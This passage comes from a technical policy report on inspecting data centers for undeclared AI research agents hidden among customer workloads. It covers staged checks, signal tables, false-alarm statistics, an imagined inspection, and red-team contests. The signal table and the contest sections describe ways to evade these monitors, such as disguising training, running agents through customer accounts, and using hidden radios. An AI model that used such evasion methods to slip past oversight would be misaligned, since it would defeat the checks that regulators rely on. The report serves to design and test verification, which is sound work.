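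The experiments would then become more important evidence than the conversation, and the inspector would have to follow them to the cluster where they ran. A treaty could also require developers to keep their models' reasoning readable, which Cankaya lists among the rules that rival states might agree on. Inspectors would then have to check whether the model actually used the reasoning it wrote.

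## Turning signals into a finding

None of the signals covered so far can show on its own that an operator is running research agents among its customers' workloads. Inspectors have to combine several, and most of the oddities they find will have innocent explanations. If they read prompts or questioned engineers after every strange meter reading, they would soon run out of time and exhaust the operator's patience.

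### The order of the checks

An inspector could arrange the checks so that each one costs more and intrudes further than the last:

1. The operator declares what each group of chips does. Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions sign such statements. A determined cheater would sign anyway, but the signatures cost almost nothing, and the later checks need a declaration to compare with.
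2. Power meters, current probes and traffic counters run all the time. If a reading departs from the declaration for several windows in a row, the inspector goes to step 3.
3. The inspector asks for an explanation and for the job records of those chips. Records that don't account for the reading, or that show an agent launching experiments, lead to step 4.
4. The inspector compares tokens, traffic and payments for the accounts involved. A gap larger than the measurement error, or a customer with no sign of an independent business, leads to step 5.
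5. Software reads and re-runs a sample of those accounts' sessions. Missing text, or a session that looks like AI research, leads to step 6.
6. People read the doubtful sessions, inspect code and interview staff.

The equipment for the early steps is fairly cheap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a simple software monitor for traffic between servers takes a couple of person-weeks to deploy. According to Cankaya, physical taps inside the building would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% of the data center's price, at least 20 times as much as taps at its edge. The last step needs little equipment but exposes trade secrets, and the operator may care more about protecting those than about saving money.

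A serious weakness of this order is that research agents that share servers with customers may never trigger the checks in step 2. Steps 4 and 5 therefore also have to be run on a random sample of unflagged accounts.

Random checks can deter cheating even if they miss most of it. Cankaya points out that a party that needs to stay hidden is deterred when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If an operator would lose ten times as much from being caught as it hopes to gain from cheating, any chance of detection above 10% is enough.

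An employee's tip can start an investigation at any step. An engineer may know the purpose of an agent's work, which meters can't measure. Scher counts whistleblower programs among the easiest measures to set up, and cites one run by the US securities regulator that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Tests of the operator's new models can also prompt an investigation, since an unexplained jump in ability may mean undeclared research. Scher warns that such results can only indicate a need to investigate, because nobody can predict well how much a given amount of research should improve a model.

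### The signals compared

| Signal | What it separates | Tested on research agents? | Who controls the reading | How hard it is to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | Training from other work | No | The operator, unless the chip signs the readings | Easy for a site's owner, harder for a cloud tenant |
| Current probe with a classifier | Training from other work | No | The inspector | The operator has to disguise the work itself, which slows training |
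| Power meter on a rack or building | Large synchronized training runs from other work | No | The inspector | Expensive in extra computing, unless batteries smooth the load |
| Signature check | Declared work from undeclared work | No | The inspector, using recordings made on the operator's chips | Hard for training, but agents declared as customers may pass without any disguise |
| Memory use and timing | Agents from people chatting | Only in descriptions of how they behave | The operator | Easy, since research agents can share the customers' servers |
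| Traffic between servers | Large training runs from inference | No | The operator, unless the inspector installs separate equipment | Trivial with the operator's software, harder with separate equipment |
| Traffic at the site boundary | Outside requests from internal ones | No | The inspector, with equipment on every line | Easy, since research agents can use the public entrance |
| Job records and token counts | Internal use from customer use | No | The operator, though banks and cloud companies keep some records | Requires a consistent false history or a false customer |
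| Re-run of sampled outputs | The declared model from other models | No | The operator keeps the text and the inspector keeps its fingerprints | Hard if the taps cover every line |
| Content of sampled sessions | AI research from other tasks | No | The same as for re-runs | Possible by disguising or dividing the work |
| Interviews and tips | Permitted purposes from forbidden ones | No | The employees | Depends on how many people know and stay silent |

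The readings inspectors can take with their own equipment are mostly useful for telling training from inference. Inspectors depend largely on the operator's records and staff for evidence of who wanted the work and why.

### Pooling false alarms

The chip-counter classifier built by Rahman and Tajdari wrongly flags 3.06% of permitted work. If that rate applies to each 30-second window, a hall of 10,000 chips doing only permitted work would produce

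10,000 × 2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 881,000 false flags a day,

where 2,880 is the number of windows in a day. The inspector could raise the threshold, since the classifier gives each window a probability of training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a cloud company to do this to spare its customers, and a regulator to prefer a low threshold that misses less. Pooling the flags reduces false alarms without giving up so much detection.

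These estimates assume for now that errors are independent, meaning that one false flag doesn't make another more likely. If the inspector divides the day into blocks of five windows and reacts only when at least three in a block are flagged, the 881,000 flags shrink to about 1,600 alarms. Counting flags over a whole day works better. A chip running only ordinary inference would collect about 88 flags, give or take 9, while an hour of undisguised training would raise its count to about 200. With an alarm at 150, the inspector would catch nearly every chip that did such training, and a hall running only ordinary inference would produce a false alarm less than once a century.

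Pooling flags across chips helps only if the inspector picks the right group. A one-hour experiment on eight chips would add about 920 flags to the hall's daily total, which varies by about that much by chance. Pooling the flags from just those eight chips would work better, but the inspector has to know from job records or network connections that the chips were working together.

Real errors often occur together. The same 881,000 flags could come from 306 chips that run an unusual but permitted program and get flagged in every window, while the other 9,694 are never flagged. Observing for longer would then only make the inspector more certain about 306 false accusations. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports an error of this kind, in which one of the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published flagged every window of the study's declared prefill as training.

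A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* windows have an average correlation of ρ (rho), which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide, they are worth only

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent windows. With a correlation of just 0.01, a day's 2,880 windows are worth about 97, and even a year's would be worth fewer than 100. The count on an honest chip would then vary by about 50 flags instead of 9. If the counts followed a bell curve, roughly a thousand honest chips would pass the 150-flag threshold every day.

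Different signals can also mislead for the same reason. A large evaluation that runs overnight may create a regular pattern in power use, keep chips busy when customer demand is low, and produce tokens that never leave the site. Because these signals share one cause, an inspector would be wrong to treat them as three independent pieces of evidence.

Kimpson and colleagues warn that their method for combining five-minute windows assumes the windows are independent, but that a steady background load at a real site could cause correlated false alarms for weeks. They recommend setting the thresholds from the site's own readings, which requires a period known to be free of cheating.

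### Why half the flags may be wrong

Most flags were wrong in the earlier examples in which research sessions were rare, and many still are when research is more common. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of agent sessions are AI research, and that a test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 sessions, 500 are research and 450 of those get flagged. So do 475 of the 9,500 others. The share of flags that are right is

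450 / (450 + 475) ≈ 49%.

Suppose an inspector runs a second test of the same quality on the flagged sessions. If its errors are independent of the first test's, 405 research sessions and about 24 others would remain flagged. About 94% of those flags would be right, although the two tests together would miss 19% of the research. If the second test made the same mistakes as the first, the share of correct flags would stay at 49%. An inspector who has flagged a session because of its text therefore learns more from finding out who paid for it than from running another program on the same text.

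### Anomalies and breaches

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, the system of checks run by the International Atomic Energy Agency. An anomaly starts an inquiry but does not prove a breach, because the operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration. A higher score is not stronger proof of a breach, because harmless undeclared work scored as high as hidden training in that study.

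When its findings are ambiguous, the IAEA often takes a new inventory of the nuclear site, which is slow and expensive, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. An inspector could do the same in a data center by re-counting every chip and re-checking every job in the suspicious racks. The expense gives the operator a reason to keep its declarations accurate. The paper also suggests a permanent commission of experts from both sides to settle misunderstandings, an idea taken from arms control.

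The parties have to agree on a procedure for handling failed checks before the first one occurs. Cankaya explains that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The checks lose much of their power to deter if the operator can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspector treats every bug as a violation.

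Some results can have a fixed meaning, such as a failure to produce text that matches a stored fingerprint. In Cankaya's design, if the text matches but a re-run gives a different output, the inspector has to investigate, because the cause could be a false statement about the settings or a technical fault. The inspector's own faults also need a limit, because a dishonest inspector could cause them on purpose and leak a bit of secret information with each one.

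### An imagined inspection

This example is invented, except for the findings credited to sources. The operator has declared that the first hall is for serving customers, and the rule forbids capabilities research there.

On a Tuesday night, the power meter on one rack detects a steady rhythm of 0.9 cycles per second for 50 minutes. The rhythm returns on three of the next four nights, and the combined evidence passes the alarm threshold.

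The inspector first looks for a harmless cause in the equipment. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of the rhythms each site's equipment is known to produce, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their instruments. The rhythm they traced to one chip's power controls lay between 0.31 and 0.45 cycles per second. Nothing on this site's list is near 0.9 cycles per second. Even a match wouldn't have proved the cause harmless, since an operator that knew the list could adjust its training to imitate an entry.

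When asked for an explanation, the night manager says staff were loading a new version of the model, but the inspector's traffic counters show no loading spike on those nights. The explanation is wrong, though the manager may simply have guessed.

The next day, the operator says the rack was running a bulk evaluation, a known innocent cause of a rhythm. The inspector clamps current probes to the rack's chips and waits for the next run. The probes show no sign of optimizer updates. Hidden training now looks unlikely, and the readings fit the operator's account.

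According to the job records, an agent started the evaluations from the account of a team responsible for service quality. Over the five nights, it tried 40 ways of making the model check its own answers to mathematics problems, and it chose each new version after reading the scores of the last. The token count matches the records, and nothing suggests that anyone altered them, but the operator never declared the job.

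The operator replies that the team wanted better answers for customers who use the existing model. The agent's notes from a sample of its sessions support this, because they cover the quality and price of each answer. But the agent also saved its results in a folder that the team building the next model can open. Two engineers say in separate interviews that the company shares all such folders by default. The access log shows no visits from the other team, but the operator keeps that log.

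Further measurements of the chips would not help, because both sides agree on what the chips did. The same 40 trials could improve a product, guide the training of the next model, or do both. Cankaya wants every investigation to attribute the anomaly to either technical error or malice, but this one has ended in a disagreement about how to classify an experiment.

The inspector can still report that the operator breached its declaration by running an undeclared job in a hall reserved for customers, and that it remains undecided whether the job was forbidden research.

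The consequences depend on how the rule treats doubtful cases. If doubtful cases count as capabilities research, as Westover and Sheffield would prefer, the evaluations broke the rule whatever the team intended. If the rule requires proof of purpose, the inspector can only sample the account more often and watch for the same method in the next model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that an operator can't commit a large violation through many small ones that nobody can prove.

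### Trials of the whole system

If the inspection system raises no alarms, the operator may be honest or the system may not work. To test the system, the parties can plant research sessions. With the operator's consent, a small team runs real research agents in the serving hall through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the analysts when or where. Other accounts run permitted work that looks similar, such as a customer's agent training a fraud detector or a safety team's bulk evaluation.

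Such a trial would measure both the detection rate and the false-positive rate for research agents. If the inspector caught all of 59 independent planted sessions, the parties could be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 5% of sessions like those. The result would not cover other kinds of session, so some of the planted sessions should resemble customer work as closely as a cheater's would, as with the known test cases for a power monitor.

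Unannounced trials test the people as well as the equipment. They can show how long an alarm takes to reach someone who will act on it and whether the operator can find the stored text when asked. Some trials should imitate a broken meter or a software fault to see whether investigators can tell a malfunction from cheating.

An untested procedure may fail when someone needs it. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, and that no member has ever done so.

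Inspectors who design their own test cases will tend to leave out the same tricks they overlooked when designing the system. IFP proposes an adversarial contest to address this. Each team would receive money to develop verification tools and a small cluster drawing less than about a megawatt. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their clusters, then run real training, reinforcement learning or inference. They could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one.

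A mock agreement that allowed customer serving but banned research agents would test the distinction directly. To make the test realistic, the clusters would also need plenty of customer traffic, including traffic from customers who use agents to train their own models. The teams trying to cheat should have private copies of the detection software, because Cankaya expects a real attacker to rehearse on a replica until an attack works reliably. They should also be allowed to try hidden radios and other secret connections, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues leave unsolved in their design for network taps.

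IFP puts the price of one rack-scale system at more than $3 million and of an ideal prototyping cluster at perhaps tens of millions, so it also proposes simpler prizes that wouldn't require organizers to supply chips. These would be for well-defined problems, such as classifying workloads from telemetry. For its pilot data center, IFP wants intelligence agencies and other skilled attackers to look for ways around the checks.

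Tests on a small cluster can reveal many of the ways to cheat, but they can't reproduce the mix of customers at a large site or the errors that affect thousands of chips at once. To measure false alarms at that scale, inspectors would have to monitor a working data center for months while they have other good reasons to believe the operator is complying.
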